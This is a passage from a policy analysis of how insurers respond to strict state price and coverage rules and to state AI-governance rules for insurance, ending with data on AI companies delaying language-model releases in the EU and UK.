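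AIG won a price increase by threatening to leave. The state approved the increase after the November 2001 election, and AIG then suspended its withdrawal for two years. Four other insurers also won increases in the weeks after the election.

A 2003 New Jersey law let insurers make moderate price changes with a quicker review and began to phase out their duty to accept nearly every driver. Mercury General, a California insurer, entered the state that year. State Farm had been dropping 4,000 drivers a month but stopped in October 2003, according to the State of New Jersey. At that pace, it would have taken more than sixteen years to drop 800,000 customers. Insurance Journal reported in November 2004 that State Farm, which still insured 580,000 vehicles, had abandoned its plan to leave.

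In its review of 2004, the New Jersey department that ran the reform also reported that Geico had returned after nearly thirty years and that companies had given drivers almost $300 million in price cuts and dividends. The insurers' trade group counted 17 new companies by 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *N.J. Drivers 'Clear Winners' Under '03 Reforms, Claims Industry Report* (2006). Critics in Massachusetts, whose governor wanted to copy the law, replied that New Jersey still had the highest premiums in the country. The reform clearly brought companies back, but the evidence that it made insurance cheap is much weaker.

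### South Carolina and Massachusetts

Until the late 1990s, about half of South Carolina's drivers were in the state's pool for people insurers did not want to cover. A law that took effect in 1999 let companies change prices by up to 7 percent without approval and ended their duty to accept every licensed driver. The number of insurers roughly doubled. An insurers' trade association told Insurance Journal in 2003 that the reform had caused the increase and had quickly emptied the pool.

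South Carolina's average premium still rose 10.4 percent in 2002, compared with 7.8 percent nationally, 5.1 percent in Georgia and 4.1 percent in North Carolina, according to Insurance Journal in 2004. This counts against the reform if its purpose was low prices. But if the old rules had kept prices below the cost of claims, prices had to rise before companies would compete for customers, and one year's figure is not enough to tell how much of the increase was catching up.

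Massachusetts went further than either state and set the prices itself. It once passed a law to switch to competitive pricing within a year, but abandoned the plan before it took effect. Drivers who paid too much for their risk were subsidizing those who paid too little by $500 million a year, and the subsidized drivers objected loudly to the change. By 2002, Worrall reported, Massachusetts had even fewer car insurers than New Jersey. In April 2008, the state began letting insurers propose their own prices, subject to review, and Progressive and Geico started selling there within about a year.

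### Individual health insurance in Kentucky and Washington

Rules on whom an insurer must accept can drive insurers out of a market faster than rules on price. In 1994, Kentucky passed a law that required companies selling health insurance to individuals to accept all applicants, offer only standard plans and stop charging sick people more. More than forty insurers stopped selling to individuals. Buyers had few options besides Anthem Blue Cross and Blue Shield and a state-run plan that lost money. The legislature loosened the rules in 1996 and repealed most of them in 1998, and insurers returned slowly.

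Washington State's 1993 law required insurers to accept everyone and to cover existing illnesses after a wait of no more than three months. It would also have required all residents to have insurance, but the legislature repealed that requirement in 1995. Insurers still had to accept everyone, so people could wait until they were ill to buy insurance. Premiums rose, more healthy people dropped out, and by late 1999 residents of most counties could not buy a new individual policy from any company. In 2000 the legislature lengthened the maximum wait to nine months, let insurers send the most expensive 8 percent or so of applicants to a state pool, and reduced the commissioner's control over prices. Insurers then resumed sales.

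When the big life insurers left Texas, rivals replaced much of the lost business because the law cost those rivals little. In Washington, the sickest customers of each company that left moved to the remaining insurers, which made staying less attractive.

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress later combined the duty to accept everyone with subsidies for buyers. *Obamacare for Homeowners Insurance* (2024), a law article from the University of Minnesota, proposes something similar for houses. The state would stop controlling prices, private insurers would compete on a public exchange, and poorer households would get larger subsidies. Price control aims both to limit what insurers charge and to make cover affordable, and the proposal separates these aims.

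### Proposition 103 in California

California's voters narrowly approved Proposition 103 in November 1988. It ordered insurers to cut prices for auto, home and most other property and liability insurance to 20 percent below their level a year earlier. It also required insurers to get the state's approval for later price changes and made the insurance commissioner an elected official. Some insurers stopped selling new policies within days, and a few announced plans to leave.

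Insurers also sued. The California Supreme Court upheld most of the measure in May 1989, but struck down a provision that let a company escape the price cut only if it was close to insolvency. The court held that every insurer was entitled to a fair return. The state and the companies then argued for years over what a fair return was, and insurers eventually refunded more than $1 billion. The largest companies stayed because California was too big a market to give up and the court's decision had made the rule less costly than the one voters approved.

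Consumer Watchdog, a group founded by the measure's author, estimates that Proposition 103 has saved drivers over $100 billion. That figure depends on a guess at what prices would have been without the law. The group also argues that insurers can adapt to almost any regulatory system and make reasonable profits. This held up well for car insurance, and it held up for home insurance until the fires of 2017 and 2018.

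Last year's claims are a fair guide to next year's for car accidents, which are frequent, but a poorer one for large wildfires, which are rare and have been getting worse. Under the regulations that followed Proposition 103, an insurer had to base the catastrophe part of its home insurance price on its average losses over at least twenty years. It could not use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible fires by computer, or charge customers for its reinsurance. If it asked for an increase of more than 7 percent, consumer groups could demand a public hearing. Many companies therefore asked for 6.9 percent.

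Suppose a company's wildfire losses were $10 million a year for eighteen years and $100 million in each of the last two, for a twenty-year average of $19 million. If the company's model predicts losses of $40 million a year but its rates can cover only the average, the company can charge for less than half of what it expects to pay, and each new policy in a risky area adds to the shortfall.

### State Farm's halt and the FAIR Plan

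Allstate stopped selling new home policies in California in late 2022. State Farm, which had about a fifth of the market, stopped taking new applications on 27 May 2023. It blamed construction costs, its growing exposure to catastrophes and the price of reinsurance. In March 2024 it said it would also drop about 72,000 existing policies on houses and apartment buildings. Other companies limited how many new customers they took.

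Most people with a policy kept it. The halt was worse for people buying a house, because mortgage lenders require insurance, and for owners in the hills whose insurer had dropped them. Many turned to the FAIR Plan, which California's property insurers run jointly under state law for people who cannot find coverage elsewhere. Its basic policy covers fire and a few other dangers, so customers need a second policy for theft or liability. The economist Sasha Indarte, citing the state insurance department, puts the plan's total exposure at $724 billion in 2026, up 230 percent since 2022.

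The FAIR Plan's growth gives private insurers another reason to sell less. If the plan can't pay its claims, they must cover the shortfall in proportion to their market share, so a company that reduces its share in California owes less. After two fires in January 2025 destroyed nearly 17,000 buildings in and around Los Angeles, the plan called on insurers for $1 billion, the first such demand in about thirty years. California Golden Fleece Awards' *Why California's Home Insurance Market Collapsed* (2025), which blames the state's regulation, warns that future demands could reach billions more.

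### The Sustainable Insurance Strategy

California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, announced his Sustainable Insurance Strategy in September 2023 and completed the main regulations shortly before the Los Angeles fires. The strategy lets insurers use approved catastrophe models to set prices and include the cost of reinsurance for their California business. In return, large companies that use the new methods have to sell more in areas at high risk of wildfire, until their market share there is at least 85 percent of their statewide share. A company that insures 10 percent of California's homes would have to insure at least 8.5 percent of those in the risky areas.

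In the payoff model, Lara raised V for companies that stayed, on a condition. He gave insurers much of what their exit had pressured the state to allow. But he also asked them to do more than come back, since a company could otherwise have used its new freedom to sell only in safe suburbs.

The fires made the strategy hard to judge. Insurers expected to pay about $40 billion, and California accounted for 28 percent of US homeowners' losses, according to Insurance Business' *California's fire year drove 28% of all US homeowners losses* (2026). In May 2025 Lara let State Farm's California subsidiary raise home insurance prices by 17 percent as an emergency measure, and the company agreed to suspend some planned cancellations.

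By September 2026 a free-market think tank had concluded that the reforms were working, though Sellers (2026), who reported this in *A free-market think-tank says California's insurance fix is working*, thought brokers had reason to be more cautious. The FAIR Plan, meanwhile, was raising its prices by 29.1 percent, according to *FAIR Plan rate hike adds to California homeowners' insurance strain* (Rosanes, 2026). On 1 December, in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*, Ding (2026) still named State Farm and Allstate as companies that had stopped writing new policies. If the reforms are working, they have not yet visibly brought back the two best-known companies.

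Its future is also uncertain. Jane Kim, a former San Francisco supervisor, won the November 2026 election for commissioner and plans to review Lara's reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She wants a public programme to insure every existing home against wildfire. Owners would have to join and pay premiums based partly on their home's fire risk and partly on its rebuilding cost. Private insurers would still sell the rest of the coverage. The legislature and the governor would have to approve the programme.

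Kim's plan would have the state take on the risk that insurers most want to avoid, which could bring them back without higher private prices. Ding reports that the fund would hold between $3 billion and $6 billion, some of which would pay for fire-resistant roofs and similar work. The 2025 fires cost insurers several times that amount, so the fund would have to buy a lot of reinsurance or borrow after a disaster.

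### Separating price rules from wildfire

Proposition 103 had been in force for almost thirty years before large home insurers began to retreat. This timing fits the explanation that insurers tolerated the rules while losses were steady, then left when losses jumped and they could not raise prices to match. It rules out the simplest argument against the measure, that strict price control by itself drives companies away.

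Insurers also leave states with looser pricing rules, such as Florida. Since the 1990s, Florida has let insurers use hurricane models reviewed by a state commission. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) ranks states by how much of insurers' requested price increases regulators granted, with California in the strictest third and Florida in the middle. Yet in about 2018, Florida's insurer of last resort provided 13 percent of the state's home insurance, while California's provided less than 10 percent.

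Hurricanes and lawsuits each explain part of national insurers' withdrawal from Florida. In 2019 the state had about 8 percent of the country's home insurance claims and three-quarters of the lawsuits over them. Smaller, weaker companies replaced the national ones, a change that Parinitha Sastry of Columbia Business School traces to 1992, the year of Hurricane Andrew. Several of the smaller companies failed between 2021 and 2023. In December 2022 the legislature made it harder to sue insurers, and new companies then entered the market.

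One insurer's failure can cause others to leave. When an insurer collapses, the other companies in the state pay its unpaid claims through a guaranty fund. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that healthy insurers sell less in states where others have failed, partly to reduce their share of these payments. This effect is unrelated to price control but resembles that of California's FAIR Plan.

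Florida is an imperfect comparison because it also regulates prices. After regulators refused a 47 percent rate increase, State Farm said in January 2009 that it would leave the state's property market. It stayed after they approved an increase of about 15 percent and let it drop up to 125,000 policies.

Many of the Great Plains and Midwestern states where hail and wind are the main danger let prices rise with losses, and insurers have mostly kept selling there, according to the NAIC's *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, a set of slides for actuaries. But homeowners pay more for less coverage. Some policies, for example, pay only the depreciated value of an old roof. Freer pricing kept insurers in the market partly by letting them pass more of the risk back to their customers.

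The NAIC slides conclude that price limits contribute to insurers' withdrawal, alongside reinsurance costs, capital and litigation. The evidence for California supports a similar conclusion. Fires caused the losses, and price rules determined whether insurers could charge for them. Nobody has measured how many of the lost policies the state would have kept if it had allowed catastrophe models in 2017.

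### How states make it hard to leave

The number of exits also depends on how difficult a state makes them. The mildest barrier is a notice requirement, such as California's rule that insurers must warn homeowners 75 days before declining to renew a policy. Under HIPAA, the federal law better known for its privacy rules, a company that leaves a state's individual health insurance market must give 180 days' notice and cannot return for five years. The ban makes it much more expensive to leave temporarily to put pressure on lawmakers.

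States also restrict non-renewal. A 2018 California law stops insurers from dropping homeowners in or next to a declared wildfire disaster area for a year. New Jersey's 1988 law let a car insurer drop only 2 percent of its customers a year, plus one more for every two new customers it accepted. These rules protect only existing customers, so a company can comply by renewing its old policies and selling no new ones, as State Farm did in California in 2023.

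New Jersey's 1990 rule on surrendering licences was the harshest of these barriers. Suppose a company loses $10 million a year on car insurance in the state and earns $15 million on home and business insurance. Without the rule, it would drop car insurance and keep the $15 million. Under the rule, it can either keep selling all of them and make $5 million or leave the state and make nothing, so it stays. Worrall objected that people who buy other kinds of insurance, including retired people who don't drive, could end up subsidising drivers.

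The same rule discourages entry. A company that sells only home and business insurance in New Jersey would put its whole $15 million at risk by trying car insurance, because it could not later stop selling car insurance alone. Fourteen insurers left in the four years after the law passed, so the rule did not stop departures, though it may have reduced or delayed them.

Courts have mostly allowed states to regulate insurers this tightly, as long as the companies can still earn a fair return. State Farm challenged New Jersey's 1990 law over new taxes and charges that insurers could not add to their prices. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1991, reading it to require that insurers still be able to earn a fair return. The California court's ruling on Proposition 103 was similar. An insurer can win a price increase on this principle, but it has to prove its case to a regulator, and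 some in New Jersey waited over a year for a decision.

Companies responded by putting their business in strict states into separate subsidiaries. State Farm and AIG sold car insurance in New Jersey through subsidiaries that operated only there, and State Farm also sells its California home policies through a separate company. If the subsidiary loses money, the parent can refuse to give it more, and regulators then have to choose between higher prices and a failing insurer. When Geico returned to New Jersey in 2004, the state emphasized that the company had the full financial backing of its owner, Berkshire Hathaway, unlike most of the companies that had used local subsidiaries.

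### Staying and charging customers elsewhere

An insurer that can neither raise its prices in a strict state nor easily leave can stay, accept the losses and raise prices in other states. This is a fourth response, alongside leaving the market, offering a separate version in the strict state and adopting one standard everywhere. Customers in other states then pay part of the cost of the strict state's rule, even though the rule does not spread to their states.

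Oh and her colleagues provide the main evidence for it. Home insurance suits such a study because one company often sells nearly the same policy in many states, and each state's regulator reviews its prices separately. They collected price filings from 2009 to 2019 in 49 states and Washington, DC. Each filing gives the price increase the insurer calculated it needed and the increase it received. In the median filing, the insurer received half the increase it had calculated. They averaged the ratio of received to needed increases for each state and sorted the states into three groups, from strictest to most lenient.

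They then compared how the same insurer changed its prices in different states after heavy losses. Prices rose after local losses in lenient states but barely moved in strict ones. Prices in lenient states also rose after losses in strict and middling states, but not after losses in other lenient states. The findings imply that an insurer selling in California, North Carolina, Virginia and New Hampshire will respond to a bad fire in California by raising prices in Virginia and New Hampshire, which are lenient, but not in North Carolina, which is strict. They also imply that after a storm in Virginia it will raise prices only in Virginia.

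When an insurer's losses in other states went from unusually low to unusually high, its prices in lenient states rose by an extra 0.94 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of their normal annual increase. The researchers projected that people in lenient states would pay $8 billion more for home insurance over ten years, $2.4 billion of it because of losses in stricter states.

The study tested whether insurers raise prices in other states because they learn about risk there from a disaster elsewhere, such as a fire in California. It compared quotes in 514 postal areas along eleven borders between a strict state and a lenient one, where houses on either side face almost the same weather. The quotes were for a standard policy with $350,000 of cover on a thirty-year-old house. After a disaster in a distant strict state, insurers with a lot of business there raised their prices by 3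 to 6 percent more on the lenient side of the border than on the strict side. If they had simply learned that the area was riskier, they should have wanted higher prices on both sides, and so should insurers with no business in the distant state.

The border test doesn't fully rule out learning as an explanation, because an insurer that had learned something might still have been unable to get a rate increase on the strict side. The difference between exposed and unexposed insurers is stronger evidence, because an insurer could learn about the risk without losing money itself.

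The researchers also estimated how much prices would have grown without these effects. The table shows average home insurance prices in 2019, with 2008 prices set to 100.

| States | Actual price | Estimated price without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 143 | 156, if regulators had granted as much as those in other states |
| Middling and lenient | 147 | 137, if losses elsewhere had affected prices no more than in strict states |

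These estimates come from adjusting past price changes and do not predict how insurers would have behaved under different rules. For instance, if strict states had allowed higher prices, more companies might have entered, and competition might have reduced the increases.

It's also puzzling that insurers could raise prices in Virginia after a Californian fire, since a company trying to maximise its profit should already have charged more if customers there would pay it. The researchers argue that large losses leave a company short of capital or under pressure from investors, so it takes more profit now at the risk of losing customers later. They found larger effects at insurers listed on the stock market, and some evidence of larger effects at companies short of capital. Competition limited the practice, and the effect was less than half as large in lenient states where local insurers held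 more of the market.

According to the NAIC slides, these spillovers between states are the most debated claim about who subsidises whom in home insurance. When a state's insurer of last resort bills private companies, anyone can trace the payments, but the shift from California to Virginia has to be inferred from price patterns. The pattern in the study is hard to explain another way, though the exact dollar amounts are less certain.

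Large insurers rarely left a state during the years the study covers. In a typical year, a large company had a 0.17 percent chance of leaving a given state, compared with 0.44 percent for a small one. Strict states lost more insurers, but the additional ones were small. Insurers cancelled or declined to renew 3.3 percent of policies a year, and the rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher in strict states. The researchers suggest that companies stay because people often buy home and car insurance together, because re-entry is expensive, and because they fear that regulators will retaliate against their other business.

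The filings end in 2019, before Allstate and State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* gives exits more weight and concludes that the gap between prices and risks has increased departures from highly regulated states. It attributes the pattern to price regulation combined with insurers' limited access to capital. An insurer can make customers in other states pay for a strict state's losses only while it has the capital to cover those losses and competitors in the other states don't undercut it.

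## AI rules for insurers: the model bulletin and the states that wrote their own

State rules on insurers' use of AI mostly add paperwork, testing and supervision, which raises the cost of complying (F in the payoff model). Unlike the price and coverage rules that drove insurers out of New Jersey and Washington, they set no limit on prices. The AI rules are the closest comparison to general AI laws in the insurance record because they cover the same technology.

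AI rules affect most insurers. In NAIC surveys, 92 percent of health insurers, 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers used AI or planned to, according to Lawson, Wang and Hopkins in *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*.

### What the model bulletin asks for

The NAIC's members approved a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. They argued until the last days over the word "bias", which appeared in five places in the draft, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. The final text does not define bias or harm. It targets "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that hurt a customer and break an existing insurance rule.

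Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, is typical of the bulletins insurers receive. The commissioner expects every insurer licensed in the state to have a written programme for AI that makes or supports decisions about customers. Senior managers should run the programme and answer to the board. It should cover each system from design to retirement and every use the insurer makes of it, from marketing to fraud detection, with tighter controls where a mistake would harm customers more.

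The insurer should also keep an inventory of its predictive models, check the quality of their data and retest them in case their accuracy drifts. If it buys data or a model from another company, it should investigate the supplier first and, "where appropriate and available", get a contractual right to audit it. Wisconsin only encourages insurers to test for unfair discrimination. Insurers don't have to file anything, but examiners can ask for all of these records.

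A commissioner can issue such a bulletin without the legislature because it explains laws the state already has. Wisconsin's cites statutes on unfair marketing, claims handling, corporate governance and rates. The bulletin itself "carries no authority" (Hilton 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*), so a regulator who wants to punish an insurer has to show that it broke an existing law.

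### Twenty-five adopters, then a halt

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and Washington, DC had adopted the model bulletin (NAIC, 2026). Twenty-one of these 25 adopted it in 2024 and four in 2025, the last being Hawaii in December. The count was still 25 in July, and at the end of August *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026) put it at about half the states.

States at first adopted the bulletin much faster than they usually adopt model laws. It reached 21 states in about thirteen months, while the NAIC's data security law took more than four years. But adoption then stalled at about the level that model laws tend to reach when states face no penalty for not adopting them. The NAIC does not require the bulletin for accreditation, and no federal body will take over if a state ignores it.

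California, Colorado, New York and Texas rely on their own texts, and 22 states have neither adopted the model bulletin nor written their own. Texas (2020), California (2022) and Colorado (2023) acted before the bulletin existed, so they were not rejecting it. New York wrote its main text after the bulletin was available, but it had already issued a letter on AI in life insurance in 2019.

The 22 states without a bulletin or AI rules of their own have not exempted AI from their laws. Sonnichsen and colleagues, writing for the NAIC, say that existing state insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside supplier makes the decision. A commissioner who agrees may see little point in issuing a bulletin. That would explain the halt in adoptions just as well as a lack of pressure does.

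The adopters' texts also differ. Connecticut added an annual certification that the NAIC's template lacks, as the law firm Day Pitney (2024) pointed out. Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026) reported that the state now wants insurers to keep testing their AI and to have a way to halt its unauthorised actions. If Connecticut goes ahead, it will have moved from the common text towards the stricter states in under three years. California's insurance department is also considering whether to add safeguards. It is surveying companies on their use of AI and has called a public workshop for 15 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

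### Colorado's regulation

Colorado's rules have the force of law. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that use it, in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. Regulation 10-1-1 implemented part of the statute for life insurers in November 2023. Since 15 October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) has also covered car and health insurers.

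Outside data includes credit scores, social media habits, shopping records, home ownership, education and court records. An insurer that uses it must set up a system, overseen by its board, to detect and correct any racial discrimination that the data or models cause. It must inventory every data source and model, record each version, and explain any material change. If a health insurer uses such a model in refusing to authorise treatment, a medical provider acting for the insurer must take final responsibility for the decision.

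Every year the insurer sends the state a report of up to ten pages, in which an officer attests that the company complies. An insurer that can't attest to this must file a plan to correct the problems. The state can fine a company that breaks the rules or suspend or revoke its licence. Car and health insurers had to comply by 1 July 2026, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) expected to be a significant burden on a short timetable.

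Colorado's regulation requires insurers to look for discrimination using quantitative tests that the state sets separately. The state published draft tests for life insurers in September 2023 and was still working on them in July 2024, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). Regulators were struggling to choose a statistical measure of unfairness.

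### New York's letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. It covers every insurer licensed in the state, but only their underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and pricing, whereas Colorado's regulation and the NAIC's bulletin cover insurers' whole business. Like the bulletin, the letter sets out the regulator's expectations under existing law. According to Willkie, the department expects insurers to show that a model is fair before they use it, while the other texts prohibit unfair results.

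The insurer first checks whether its outside data stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or disability. It then works through three questions:

1. Does the data or model hurt people in a protected group more than similar customers outside it? If not, the insurer can stop.
2. If so, is there a legitimate and lawful reason for the difference? Without one, the insurer has to change the model and start again.
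3. If there is a reason, would a less discriminatory method meet the same business need? If one exists, the insurer should adopt it and test that too. Otherwise it may keep the model but must repeat the search at least once a year.

New York does not say how large a difference is too large. Insurers do not have to collect new data on customers' race, and they have to run the numerical tests only if they can reasonably infer race from data they already hold. The letter mentions, but does not endorse, a common method of estimating race from surname and address.

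### One life insurer in three states

Suppose a life insurer sells in Wisconsin, Colorado and New York. It buys scores based on applicants' credit records, shopping habits and home ownership, and uses them to decide who can skip the medical exam.

In Wisconsin, an insurer that uses a supplier's score adds it to its written AI programme, investigates the supplier and keeps the paperwork ready for an examiner. The insurer can use the score without testing it for racial effects, though the commissioner encourages such tests.

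In Colorado, the insurer must also list the score and its data sources in the inventory, send the state an annual report signed by an officer, and test for racial discrimination using the state's method once one exists. It must give rejected applicants enough information to do something about the decision.

In New York, a life insurer has to test a score before using it to decide which applicants can skip the medical examination. Suppose 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants in similar health can skip it. The second figure is 70 percent of the first, and the insurer decides that this is a disproportionate effect. It has a legitimate reason for using the score, which helps predict how long people live. But when it removes home ownership and shopping habits from the score, the figures become 57 and 50 percent, a ratio of 88 percent, and the score predicts almost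 as well. The insurer should switch to the revised score and test it again.

New York also requires insurers to tell applicants more. If an insurer won't let applicants skip the examination, it has 15 days to tell them why and must let them check the data behind the decision. If it turns them down or charges them more because of the score, it must name the source of the information and disclose whether it used AI and an outside supplier. It can't withhold these details on the ground that the supplier's formula is secret.

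| | Wisconsin (model bulletin) | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices covered | All | All, in life, car and health insurance | Underwriting and pricing |
| Tests for discrimination | Encouraged | Required, by the state's method | Expected before use and regularly afterwards, by the insurer's own method |
| Reports to the state | On request | Every year, signed by an officer | On request |
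| What customers learn | That AI is in use | Enough to act on an adverse decision | Specific reasons and data sources |

Colorado asks for more reporting, and New York for earlier testing and fuller explanations, so a company that wants a single AI programme for the whole country has to do more than either state demands. Much of that would be cheap to apply everywhere, since one committee and one inventory can serve all three states. The letters to applicants are also cheap to vary by state. It is less clear whether the insurer should vary the score. It could use the shorter version only in New York, but it would then have to maintain two models and explain to a regulator in Wisconsin why it kept the less fair one there.

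Many national groups have another option because they already sell in New York through a separate company. That company must follow the letter, but its parent does not have to. If both use the same model, however, the New York company has to test it, and the parent will find it hard to ignore the results.

Colorado also allows a kind of partial exit. An insurer that uses no outside data only has to file a signed statement each year saying so, and is exempt from the rest of the framework. The regulation does not make clear whether an insurer could sign if it stopped using the data for Coloradans but kept using it for everyone else.

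### No reported departures

Ross (2025) and Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, describe how regulators disagreed over AI rules. Their 2025 and 2026 articles mention no insurer that left a state because of the rules, dropped a model there, or applied Colorado's or New York's tests nationally.

A large insurer leaving a state over AI rules would make the news, so it probably hasn't happened. But many insurers could have stopped using a credit-based score in Colorado, or adopted New York's three questions in every state, without anyone outside the companies and their regulators knowing. Regulators see the New York tests only if they ask for them. Colorado receives a report every year but keeps the reports confidential under state law.

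It's also too early to conclude that insurers can tolerate strict AI rules. Car and health insurers in Colorado have had to comply fully only since July 2026, and the rules most likely to make a company leave, such as a test that forces it to give up a profitable model, came last or have yet to affect insurers. The record shows only that governance duties alone, in states as different in size as Colorado and New York, have not led to anything like the withdrawals that followed price controls.

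Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, told Ross that insurers resisted the state's 2021 statute but were "exceptionally happy" to have it in 2026, when Colorado's new general AI law left them out because their own regulator already supervised their use of AI. Conway has an interest in saying so, but his account is plausible, since a firm that has already paid to satisfy one regulator gains nothing from having a second.

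### The dispute over a model law

Conway wants the NAIC to turn the bulletin into a model law. He makes a similar argument to his colleagues, that if insurance regulators don't act, other state agencies or the federal government will. The NAIC asked for comments on a possible law in May 2025, and its AI working group discussed the question six times that year.

The members disagreed about whether a model law was needed. At a meeting on 29 September 2025, Conway called progress "vitally important" and suggested starting with rules on what insurers must disclose to customers. Vermont's deputy commissioner, Mary Block, was considering a disclosure rule and said a model to borrow from would make it easier. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, didn't rule out that regulators might need a law, but he thought one might be premature and wanted them to learn what companies were doing first. Colton Schulz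 of North Dakota asked what a law would add to the bulletin, which his state was then rewriting in its own words. In May 2026, North Dakota was not among the states that had adopted the bulletin.

Insurers mostly sided with Ommen, arguing that existing law may be enough and that nobody had shown a gap in it. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that people could always call an AI rule premature, because the technology keeps changing.

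The best evidence for a law comes from the NAIC's own survey of health insurers. Lawson and colleagues report that nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias, although the bulletin recommends it. Some of those insurers may sell only in states that never adopted the bulletin, so the figure does not measure how well the bulletin works where it applies. But it does suggest that encouragement leaves many models without regular testing. Meanwhile, customers have sued under existing law. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let a suit proceed that accuses the health insurer Cigna of using AI to deny claims without proper review.

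In 2025 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state legislators, introduced a rival model act that would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny a claim, after checking the AI's output. It is based on a bill that failed in Florida. Insurers' trade associations objected that it treated every kind of AI and every line of insurance alike. The proposal bears out part of Conway's warning, since legislators had already begun to write their own rules.

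By late August 2026 the NAIC still had no AI model law. Conway again called for one at its summer meeting and said other commissioners agreed on the need to act. The members had focused on the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a common set of questions that examiners use to get evidence of how insurers govern and test their AI systems. Twelve states were testing it, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). They included Colorado and Iowa, which disagree over whether to have a model law, and Florida and Louisiana, which have no AI bulletin. In September the NAIC widened the trial to machine learning, Law360 reported in *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Regulators planned to consider adopting the supplement at their fall meeting.

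The supplement could do more for uniformity than another round of bulletins. A company that must answer the same questions in twelve states has good reason to prepare one set of answers, and examiners can ask those questions without a new statute. But Ommen's side can also cite the supplement as a reason to wait.

### Rules for the companies that supply the models

The life insurer in the example bought its score, and no insurance department directly regulates the seller. The bulletin puts no duties on suppliers, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted, and smaller insurers may lack the bargaining power to make a supplier cooperate. A group the NAIC set up to work on the problem published a draft framework on 9 December 2025. It would require suppliers of data and models to register with state insurance departments, according to Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*.

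The proposal covers products that directly affect consumers. By March 2026 the group was considering industry comments that might narrow it, Foley reported in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Nevada's regulators offered a compromise that would keep a model's mathematics confidential but let customers learn that an outside model had affected them and correct errors in the data. The group aimed to prepare a revised version for possible adoption at the fall 2026 meeting, according to Carlton Fields (2026).

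Registration would bring AI companies closer to the state licensing that insurers face. The decision to leave a state could then fall to an AI supplier, which could stop selling to insurers there if it found the state's terms too strict. A small insurer that depended on the supplier's model would have to find another or do without, even if it had been willing to comply.

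## AI products delayed, withheld or blocked under local rules

No insurer has visibly left a state over its AI rules, but AI companies have repeatedly kept products out of places with strict rules. They have seldom left those places altogether. More often they withhold one model or feature, keep selling everything else, and in many cases release the withheld product weeks or months later.

### 375 language models in three markets

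The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's EU and UK releases with its US release. Where a model came later or never came, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

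The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of their releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Overall, roughly nine in ten models were available in Europe as soon as they were in the US.

The 68 delays and non-releases that GovAI counts are not necessarily 68 different models, or 18 percent of the total. About 41 of the 375 models (11 percent) were late in the EU and about 26 (7 percent) in the UK. These add up to roughly 68, so the figure almost certainly counts a model twice if it was late in both markets. If every model that came late to the UK also came late to the EU, only about 41 different models were affected.

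Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, but people in the EU waited 71 days to use it on Anthropic's website. For a time, the model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. European developers could build on it from the first day through the interface Anthropic sells to businesses. Under the GDPR, a business that builds on a model takes on much of the responsibility for its customers' data, while Anthropic bears that responsibility for people who use its own chatbot. This may explain why only the website was late. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

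GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. It affected models that handle images, sound or live video more often than models that handle only text. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three cases are in neither group.

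The UK kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU, so comparing the two markets is a rough test of how much enforcement matters. The EU had more delays, even though it has more than six times as many people and companies should be less willing to miss a larger market. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models. The launch of Google's chatbot Bard fits this explanation. It opened to people in the United States and the UK in March 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Language may also have played a part, because a product made for Americans works in Britain without translation, while the EU has 24 official languages.

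Delays became rarer over the eight years. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies brought every publicly released model to the EU and the UK without delay. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies had built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had made the rules clearer. The explanation about clearer rules matches the case for waiting in the payoff model, because a company has less reason to hold a product back once regulators have answered its questions about earlier ones.

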